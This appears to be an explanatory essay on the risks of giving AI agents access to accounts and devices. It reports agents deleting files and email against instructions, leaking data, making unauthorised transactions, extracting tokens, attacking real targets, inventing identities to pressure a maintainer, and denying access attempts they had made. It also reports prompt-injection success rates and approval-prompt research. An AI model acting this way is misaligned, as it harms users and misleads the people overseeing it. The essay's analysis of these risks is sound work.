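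Muse, Meta's agent for consumers, also used access that its user didn't know it had. It reminded a Meta employee, who had it on her own phone, to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She told colleagues she had "definitely" not given it access to other apps, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. A colleague had discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which can include the text of incoming messages.

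Reuters then reproduced the result with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers told Muse to read Signal messages, it got them from notifications on an Android phone, and through accessibility and screenshot permissions on a Mac. The same request failed on an iPhone. These tests show that Muse could read the messages when asked, but the evidence that it did so unasked comes from the employee's post.

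Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google likewise said that Android users must deliberately allow access to notifications. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* relays Meta's statement to Ars Technica that its employees use versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. However, Reuters' tests suggest that the problem isn't confined to employees.

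The companies and the employee could both be right, because a person can tap "Allow" without knowing what the permission covers. For example, access to notifications can include private messages and login codes, even though it sounds trivial.

Apple restricted the Mac permissions that week, but IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that permissions people had already granted stay in force. Signal blocked screenshots of its app. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called that fix incomplete because an agent might still read files stored on the device, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

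William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the term and a set of class notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not yet edited anything.

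Claude could reach the syllabus even though it wasn't part of the job, and no forgotten token was involved. Someone in Baude's position who imagined the worst outcome of renumbering pages would probably have thought of wrong numbers. Asking "can I undo it?" would have worked better, because the answer didn't depend on predicting how the files might disappear. Dropbox had kept copies, and Baude recovered the files from there. Tom's Hardware quotes no reply from Anthropic.

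### Two harmless grants combined

Shane Mac, who runs the software company XMTP Labs, used several of xAI's Grok Bots as personal assistants. One had access to his bank account and was supposed to send a monthly summary only to him. Another had access to his company's Slack. In October, a bot posted the summary under Mac's name in a Slack channel where other executives could see his balance, income and spending, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*.

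The finance bot couldn't use Slack, but the two bots could exchange messages. The finance bot's title, "CFO", apparently led the other bot to treat the executives' channel as the right place for its report. Mac wrote that nobody had prompted the bots to do this. He disconnected all his personal accounts from them for the time being.

Each grant of access looks reasonable alone. The finance bot only needed to read bank data, and PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes the bank connection xAI launched in September as read-only. If Mac used that connection, the bot couldn't have moved money, and someone who lets agents read but not write would have approved it. The Slack bot could post but had no bank data of its own. A careful owner could have approved one in September and the other in October without considering them together.

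Listing everything the two bots could do would have come closer to identifying this failure, because the list would have included both access to private data and a way to send it out. But the lethal trifecta also requires untrusted content, and this leak involved no attacker. Mac needed to know that the bots could talk to each other, which he couldn't have learned from either permission.

### Orders to stop that had no effect

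Summer Yue, who works at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm actions with her before taking them. It began deleting her email without doing so, and she had to rush to stop it by hand, as Pring (2026) reports in *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*.

Anyone who lets an agent tidy an inbox can imagine it deleting the wrong thing. But an owner who has told the agent to ask first may stop counting that as a risk, because the instruction seems to prevent it. The owner has then overlooked that the safeguard itself can fail, since nothing forces the agent to obey the instruction. Crane made a similar assumption about his coding agent, which had written rules against destructive actions. When he asked the agent afterwards to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken.

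An order to stop can also fail because it doesn't control the feature that is running. NewCore, which sells security for agents, found that two Grok Bots had tried 31 times over five days to reach its employees' connected apps without approval. One employee had turned down a bot's offers of recurring help four times in an afternoon. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the bot replied that it would stop offering, but the next morning it tried to open the employee's calendar, email and Slack. It later denied having made any requests.

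xAI said that the requests came from a built-in feature that checks connected apps in the background, and that it wasn't a security flaw. It has since let companies switch the feature off, but leaves it on by default. None of the 31 attempts reached any data, because NewCore sends its employees' agents through a gateway that rejects any request nobody has approved within three minutes. The refusal in the chat did nothing, while the gateway worked without the bot's cooperation.

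### Copies that outlast revocation

In August, the founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct, a personal assistant then in private testing, from her Google account. Three hours later it summarised emails from that account. The connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her email for later searches, according to AI Incident Database's *Claire Vo*.

Someone who connects an inbox to an AI assistant can easily foresee that it might expose a private message, and can plan to disconnect it at the first sign of trouble. But disconnecting it does not delete what the company has already copied. Vo found this out because the assistant visibly used the copies. Otherwise, she might still believe that disconnecting it was enough.

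Peter Yang, a product designer, reported that the AI assistant Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked. The company later added a control for deleting outside data, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*. That same week, an investor complained that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, the company later said it took testers' security concerns seriously and had stopped the assistant from doing certain things.

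Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after Vo's report, still treats disconnecting and deleting as separate steps. A user can cut off Instinct's access to Google by asking the assistant or changing a setting. The policy tells users to delete their Instinct account if they want to delete what Instinct has already collected from Google. A careful person could find this out before connecting anything, but only if they suspected that the two steps were different.

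### Why people miss these paths

Crane didn't know what his token could do, and thinking harder about test systems wouldn't have told him. In other cases, people know the relevant fact but don't recall it. Baude presumably knew that his computer held a syllabus, and would have agreed at once that losing it mattered, but a question about page numbers gave him no reason to think of it.

Psychologists have studied how easily people overlook causes they would accept if someone named them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and on average they gave about 8 to "all other problems".

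Other people saw the diagram with three of the named branches missing. People who saw the full version had assigned 39 of 100 failures to those branches, so "all other problems" should have risen from 8 to about 47, but it rose to only 14. A second group, whose diagram lacked the other three branches, should have put about 61 failures in that category but put 23. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

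Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed a less worrying explanation. People may have moved the missing causes into the remaining branches, for example by counting some ignition faults as battery faults, rather than wholly forgetting them. This probably explains part of the result, but it would be little help to someone choosing permissions, because a user who files every danger under "the agent makes a mistake" still doesn't learn to check an old token.

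The designer's setup screen was like one of the shortened diagrams. It listed her bank account, card, email and drive, but omitted the passwords she could reset by email and the copies the agent's company would keep. Such a list can look complete, and the user can't tell from it how much is missing.

The way people divide up a danger also affects how likely they think it is. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

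s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

When someone breaks A into parts A1 and A2, the parts usually bring more to mind than the whole did:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Suppose a designer assigns a support of 2 to "the agent causes trouble with my email" and a support of 8 to "it doesn't". She puts the chance of trouble at 2/10, or 20 percent. Then she divides trouble into a bad reply, a leaked contract and a stolen password reset, and assigns each a support of 1. Her estimate is now 3/11, or about 27 percent, although she has learned nothing new.

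In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated a 58 percent chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent. Doctors show the same "unpacking" effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), doctors read a description of a patient with abdominal pain and a list of possible diagnoses. When the list named two diagnoses, they gave "none of the above" a probability of about 50 percent. When it named three more, they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined probability of about 69 percent.

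This affects the bearable-loss rule even though the rule ignores likelihood. People leave an outcome out of P, the set they regard as realistic, when it seems far-fetched, and a vague description makes it easier to dismiss. But unpacking doesn't make people's estimates accurate. In the experiment on deaths, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes added up to well over 100 percent. Someone who lists many disasters may overestimate the risk and refuse a useful agent.

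In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people could judge an event less likely when its description listed unusual examples than when it listed none. A warning about giving an agent access to email might therefore worry people less if it names only bizarre attacks than if it names none.

Another technique, the premortem, is meant to get more causes out of the same person. People imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why, instead of being asked what might go wrong. Klein (2007), who popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, says earlier research found that imagining the outcome this way makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

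That claim is stronger than the research supports. The research is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, also called *Back to the Future* but unrelated to NIST's post. People explained an outcome more fully when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference. The experiments didn't test whether the explanations would turn out to be correct.

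In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful for someone about to click "Allow", but people can become more doubtful without identifying the failure that would occur.

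A premortem still takes the designer only a few minutes. She could write, "It is next March, and the agent has lost me my biggest client. How?" The question shifts her attention from the invoices that dominated her first answer to the client's letters and files. But she can only draw on what she already knows. In a premortem, staff at PocketOS might well have written "we lost the database" without realising that a token for web domains could delete it.

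### What experienced users remember

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in particular in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft and Georgia Tech. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. From these they built MANDATE, a list of 23 ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. The list covers much more than delegation regret, including agents that misreport what they did or keep running without making progress.

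A language model sorted the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one such failure. The most common failure, at 15.4 percent of all those described, was an agent continuing to use time and money without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0 percent, going beyond the task 7.5 percent, taking a consequential step without asking 4.2 percent, and exposing information 2.5 percent.

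The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each participant first described, without help, a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure. The rest gave vague or general answers. Together, the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

Next, each participant read short scenarios, based on real posts, that illustrated five of the categories, and said whether they had experienced each failure. For every one of the 23 categories, at least one person said they had. The gap between recall and recognition was widest for excessive flattery and apology. Nobody had mentioned it unprompted, yet 13 of the 16 people who read about it said it had happened to them. Across the categories, how often people recalled a failure unprompted had almost no relationship to how often they said they had experienced it when shown a scenario (a rank correlation of −0.06,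 where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

Mittal and colleagues conclude that people need cues to remember the range of failures they have met. The 14 categories are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the survey asked each person for only one story. If 36 people each described one failure, and all 23 categories were equally likely to come up, they would cover only about 18 on average. Uneven frequencies would lower that number further. People may also have left out flattery because it seemed too trivial. The better evidence is that half of these frequent users didn't give a specific example of a failure when asked for one.

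Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more severe categories as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Bypassing a security control and acting without permission were among the severe failures they expected to miss. They considered needless requests for permission fairly harmless.

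If those ratings are right, a trial period has another weakness besides its length. A month without visible trouble is evidence against obvious failures, such as a wrong payment, but little evidence against a leak. NewCore found the 31 attempts in its gateway records, and they didn't appear in the bot's own history.

Participants judged how noticeable a failure was from a written scenario, and nobody measured whether they would have caught it during real work. A person may also rate a failure as serious partly because it sounds hidden. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only read about it. Experience may have corrected exaggerated fears, or the people who responded may have met the milder and more visible cases.

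Experience didn't always lead people to a stronger fix, either. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it tended to suggest checking its work or rewriting its instructions. Mittal and colleagues regard the experienced users as more pragmatic, which is probably fair for a coding mistake, since better instructions take little effort and often work. For an irreversible loss, changing permissions seems to be the better answer, since Yue and Crane both already had instructions in place.

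The study has other limits. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so one or two answers could shift a result noticeably. Almost half the participants were software engineers, and the Reddit communities were largely about coding. The program that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. The survey measured how well people remember past failures, which is easier to study than how well they predict future ones. It can't show that people who remember more would also foresee more, though it would be odd if cues helped people remember failures but didn't help them predict any.

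### What to put on a written checklist

Frequent users recognise far more failures than they name unprompted, so a person deciding whether to give an agent access should read a list of failures before trying to think of their own. A list can also include facts that no premortem would produce. If Crane had read about someone else's token, he might have looked up what his own could do.

The wording should be concrete. "Data exposure" is easy to agree with and forget, while "the assistant still has my email after I disconnect it" gives the user something to check. Separate lines work better than one broad heading because people pay more attention to a danger when it is split into parts. Ordinary cases should come before exotic ones. Wherever possible, each line should be a question the user can answer by looking something up, because an answer that relies on guessing how the agent will behave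 is no better than the user's original guess.

None of these studies tested whether a checklist makes people grant access more wisely. The car experiment suggests how a checklist could do harm. A user who ticks every box may think the matter is settled and pay even less attention to what the list leaves out. MANDATE has 23 categories, but none clearly covers a company that keeps its own copies after a user disconnects. A blank line at the end marked "something else" is a weak reminder on its own, so the designer still needs the cap on her card.

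She writes six questions based on the incidents and answers them for her new grant.

| Question | What she finds |
|---|---|
| What can the agent reach on my devices besides what I chose to connect? | Its phone app asks for access to notifications. |
| What else is within reach of the files it works on? | Nothing. The folder holds only invoices. |
| Can it pass information to another agent or app? | She has only one agent. She will ask again before adding a second. |
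| How would I stop it if it ignored me? | She can freeze the card through its issuer and cancel the agent's access in her email and drive settings. She tries each once. |
| What will the company still have after I disconnect? | Copies of her clients' letters, unless she deletes them separately. |
| How would I find out that something had gone wrong? | The card can alert her to every payment. Nothing would alert her to a copied letter. |

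The first answer reveals a risk she had missed. She had thought that a stranger who used the agent to read her password-reset emails would still need the code her bank sends to her phone. But if the code arrives by text message, it also appears as a notification, and an agent with access to her inbox and notifications could read both the reset link and the code. She therefore refuses to give the agent access to her notifications.

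## Whether likelihood should count as well as severity

The designer's six questions helped her find out what could go wrong, but not how likely any of it is. None of her decisions so far has depended on likelihood. Under the bearable-loss rule, a theft that hits one user in ten counts as much as one that hits one in a million, as long as she considers both realistic. The cap on her card depends only on what the agent could spend.

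Critics of worst-case rules argue that people who ignore likelihood will give up benefits to avoid unlikely harms. Defenders reply that nobody knows the probabilities, that attackers choose when to strike, and that some losses are too large to recover from, however rare they are.

### The case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), which is mainly about terrorism, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects to people who imagine a disaster and then act as though it were certain. He complains that they weigh the risks of a decision but not its benefits, and that they demand proof that the disaster is impossible, which nobody can give. The same reasoning can justify opposite choices. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country without one might run short of electricity. Schneier adds that worst-case thinking draws attention away from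 what people know and towards what they can imagine.

The bearable-loss rule ignores benefits, so the complaint about benefits applies fully to it. The complaint about proof applies less, because the rule covers only outcomes that the person finds realistic. That complaint seems to apply more to the maximum loss, which includes everything the scope allows, however far-fetched. But someone who finds the maximum loss too high can reduce the scope instead of refusing the agent. The designer did this with a new card and a shared folder, and kept most of the help she wanted. Schneier's examples are mostly choices between doing something and not doing it, so his objection is weaker where the possible loss is easy to limit.

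In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with strong feelings about an outcome pay too little attention to its likelihood. In one experiment he describes, people imagined facing a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They offered a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the median payments were $1 and $18.

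Sunstein's own experiment was less clear. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average amount by 173 percent when he described the cancer plainly and by 81 percent when he described it gruesomely, but the difference between those increases wasn't statistically significant. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a stronger result, in which a tenfold change in a vividly described cancer risk made no difference to what people would pay.

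For many people, a stranger reading their private messages is probably more like the shock than the $20 penalty. If so, they may refuse to give an agent access because the thought of it is horrible, however unlikely it is.

People can also neglect probability by treating a small risk as zero. Sunstein cites insurance research in which people would pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but far more than the risk's average cost above it. The bearable-loss rule has a similar threshold, because it counts an outcome in full if the person finds it realistic and ignores it otherwise. A slight change in how likely the outcome feels can therefore reverse the decision.

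The designer's first mistake was worrying too little when she approved everything on the setup screen. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that picturing a disaster can help people like her, because they are more likely to protect themselves when they think of real cases that went wrong. He also accepts in *Probability Neglect* that when people can't assign probabilities, they may do well to focus on the worst case, as in maximin. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can assign probabilities to an agent's failures.

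### Expected loss

The usual way to include likelihood is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size:

expected loss = p × L.

If several losses are possible, the person adds up the results. Suppose that under her original grant, the designer had a 0.2 percent chance each year of losing the whole $23,000. Her expected loss would be 0.002 × $23,000 = $46 a year. Suppose also that the agent saves her three hours a month. If she values her time at $40 an hour, that is worth $1,440 a year, about 31 times the expected loss. These figures are invented, but they show how a frightening outcome can have a small average cost if it is unlikely enough.

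She could still reasonably refuse. Suppose 500 designers each give an agent the same access. Together they save $720,000 worth of time in a year, and on average one of them loses $23,000. That designer gets none of the others' savings, has no money for rent and owes $5,000 on her card. An insurance fund could have covered her loss if each designer had paid in $46. Without insurance or a refund from the bank, she bears the whole loss herself, even though the group is far better off.

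Expected loss also counts every dollar equally, although losing the last $1,000 in an account usually hurts more than losing the first. Based on expected loss alone, the designer should accept any yearly chance of disaster below $1,440 / $23,000, or about 6.3 percent. But few people would accept a one-in-sixteen chance each year of losing all their savings to gain three hours a month.

If she has a 0.2 percent chance of losing the $23,000, refusing makes sense only when that loss would be as bad for her as losing $720,000 in small amounts she could afford. It probably wouldn't be that bad for someone with other savings, but it might be for someone who would lose their home and business.

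The same arithmetic applies to precautions. With the capped card, weekly checks and her password resets sent elsewhere, the most the designer can lose is $3,000. If the chance of theft stays at 0.2 percent, her expected loss falls from $46 to $6 a year. That saves $40, the value of one hour of her time, so on average the precautions are barely worth setting up. They are worthwhile mainly because they limit her loss to an amount she could survive.

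### Small chances repeated many times

All of this assumed that the designer knew her yearly chance of disaster. If each action has a probability p of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that sorts email and pays bills might take 5,000 actions a year, or about 14 a day. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 99.3 percent. If each has a 0.001 percent chance, it is about 4.9 percent. A user who judges each action separately might treat both rates as zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1.2 percent.

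Most failures do little harm, so a 99.3 percent chance of at least one failure doesn't make the designer almost certain to lose her savings. She would need a separate p for each kind of loss. Her yearly chance of losing everything would be 0.2 percent if her agent failed that badly only about once in 2.5 million actions.

She can't check a rate that low from experience. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in N, she would need to see about 3N actions in a row without a failure. For one in 2.5 million, that is 7.5 million actions, which would take her agent 1,500 years.

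The formula is also wrong when failures are related. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice may misread the next one in the same layout. Failures from planted attacks are even more closely related, because one successful wording can work on thousands of agents. The number of attempts also depends on the attacker. The designer might receive no malicious emails for a year and then 50 in an afternoon, perhaps after someone discovers a weakness in the model she uses.

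Tests on an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, show how wrong the formula can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6 percent of the time in ten attempts and 63 percent in 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 100 would have been about 99 percent. It was probably lower because some situations were much easier to attack than others. An average rate therefore overstates the danger for users whose agents resist the attack and understates it for those whose agents don't.

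### How often prompt injections succeed in tests

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and recent cards give the success rates of prompt injection attacks. Several of the figures below come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts, in Anthropic's card | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
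| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts, in OpenAI's card | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attempt | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the first group of results, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies' newer models resist attacks much better than the ones they replaced. But GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two groups, so the companies probably used different attacks or settings, and Claude's 2.0 percent can't be fairly compared with Astra's 8.5 percent. Astra's lowest figure is also the least independent, because it comes from a test with the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models.

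Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 31.5 to 0.5 percent per attempt, according to another VentureBeat article. A user who runs the same model through a different company's agent may not get those safeguards.

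The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. That is a very good result, but it is still consistent with a weakness in up to about 2.3 percent of similar situations. Attackers will also look for situations that the test left out.

None of these figures gives the designer's yearly risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use. To calculate her yearly risk, the designer would also need the chance that someone attacks her, which tests of a model don't measure. Suppose her agent uses Astra and a determined attacker who makes 15 attempts has an 8.5 percent chance of succeeding. If every user faces such an attacker each year, her yearly risk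 is 8.5 percent. If only one in a hundred does, it is 0.085 percent.

### How often agents overreach in tests

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would go beyond its instructions in simulated email, messaging, browsing and sales programs. Under the default policy, which specifies when the agent should ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests and leaked data in 4.5 percent. It took no destructive actions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4 percent. OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, so these rates should be higher than in ordinary use.

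To get closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra, or 0.063 percent, as behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

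At that rate, 5,000 similar tasks would have about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one serious case. But these were software tasks at an AI company, where agents have access to servers and credentials that the designer doesn't own. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, so it may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI regards the results more as an additional signal about risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety for the public.

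The most alarming rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

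Ten in 122 is about 8 percent, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of 35, and the other five models had none. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The conditions also differed from those a designer would set. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and, in some runs, mistakenly made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The incident shows that capable agents can deceive strangers without being told to, but the 8 percent figure can't be used to estimate how likely an agent that pays invoices is to do the same.

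A later AISI test, described in OpenAI's card, is more useful to ordinary users. Astra faced difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in two of 500. Telling an agent what is off limits seems well worth the few seconds it takes. But the two remaining cases, and the owners whose agents ignored their orders, are reasons not to rely on it.

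A better model can still be worse in some respects. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, though it was less likely to overreach in OpenAI's office and coding tests. The designer can't rely on a model's general reputation for safety and would need results from tasks like hers.

### What incident collections leave out

Public collections of incidents record real failures rather than simulated ones, but they don't record how often people used agents without a failure, so they can't by themselves show how likely one is. Suppose a database contains 200 thefts from users of a certain agent. That is one theft for every 100 users if 20,000 people use the agent, but one for every 100,000 if 20 million do. Reports can also rise every year while the risk to each user falls, because more people are using agents.

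Reported failures are an uneven sample, since striking cases attract the most reports and victims of a quiet leak may not know about it. Mittal and colleagues found failures in about 2.7 percent of the Reddit posts they collected, but many people presumably posted because something had gone wrong.

Such collections are useful for finding out what can happen and for checking whether a particular grant of access allows it. They can't provide the probability needed to calculate expected loss.

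### Which losses the designer can put a number on

The designer can take likelihood into account for routine mistakes, because she can measure how often they happen and afford the losses while she learns. She expects the agent to make 120 payments a year, averaging $120 each. If one in a hundred goes wrong and she never gets the money back, she loses about $144 a year, a tenth of what the agent's help is worth to her.

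A trial of three months, or 30 payments, is enough to test this. If there are no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. At 10 percent, the wrong payments would cost $1,440 a year, the same amount the agent saves her. An error-free trial would therefore show that the agent is probably worth having, even though it wouldn't show that errors are rare.

She has no usable probability of losing her savings. The test results can help her choose a model, preferably by comparing models within the same test, and they are a reason to prefer an agent that includes its developer's safeguards. But they can't confirm that the yearly chance of losing everything is 0.2 percent rather than 2 percent. If she considered only the average outcome, she would accept either figure, since both are below 6.3 percent. She keeps the cap because she couldn't recover from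 losing $23,000.

Her clients' letters are harder to assess, since she knows neither the chance of a leak nor how much harm it would do. She could guess both and multiply them, but the result would be no more reliable than the guesses, and her clients would bear part of the loss without sharing the benefit. So during the trial she gives the agent access only to the invoice mailbox. The agent saves her less time this way, but she can still judge its accuracy from the 30 payments.

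## Whether approval prompts or automated review stop unwanted actions

An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse an action just before the agent takes it. The software around the model holds the action until the user answers, so a prompt is stronger than an instruction to ask first, which Summer Yue's agent ignored when it deleted her email. Many people expect an agent to ask before it does anything serious, so they would find the designer's precautions excessive. If it does ask, she could grant broad access and refuse a bad payment when the agent proposes it.

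An approval prompt protects the user only if the user refuses unwanted actions. Critics say people soon stop reading the prompts, and some of these critics prefer automated review, in which a second model or classifier, rather than the user, allows or blocks the agent's actions.

### The case for asking the user

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people must take part in these decisions because only they know what they want. Requests are usually imprecise, and sometimes the missing information is nowhere a model could find it. Suppose the designer has disputed a printer's bill over the phone. The agent finds the bill in her inbox, unpaid and due tomorrow. A reviewing model would have good reason to approve the payment, but she would refuse it.

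Malicious text that fools the agent may also fool a model reviewing its actions. Approval prompts let the user answer directly, so nobody has to infer their wishes from a vague request.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to common practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined asked users to approve actions while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. This argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made automated review the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

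The paper makes a good case that some decisions need a person. Its case for the prompts people get today is much weaker, because it concedes that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic post.

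A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions are probably harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

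Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it can't explain most of the approvals, because more than four in five testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it. Testers may not have understood the command, or they may not have cared what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs.

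Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. One prompt asked to run a setup script with an ordinary name, and the user couldn't have learned from the prompt that the script contained harmful code. The reports don't measure how often prompts work, because a user who refuses a bad deletion has no damage to report.

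Developers also admit to approving actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among everyone else. Checking the finished code carefully doesn't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete a file or copy a password without leaving a trace in that code.

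Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. It probably doesn't mean that hearing about accidents makes people careless, and all of these answers are self-reported. But having read about Jer Crane's database doesn't mean the designer will read prompts carefully.

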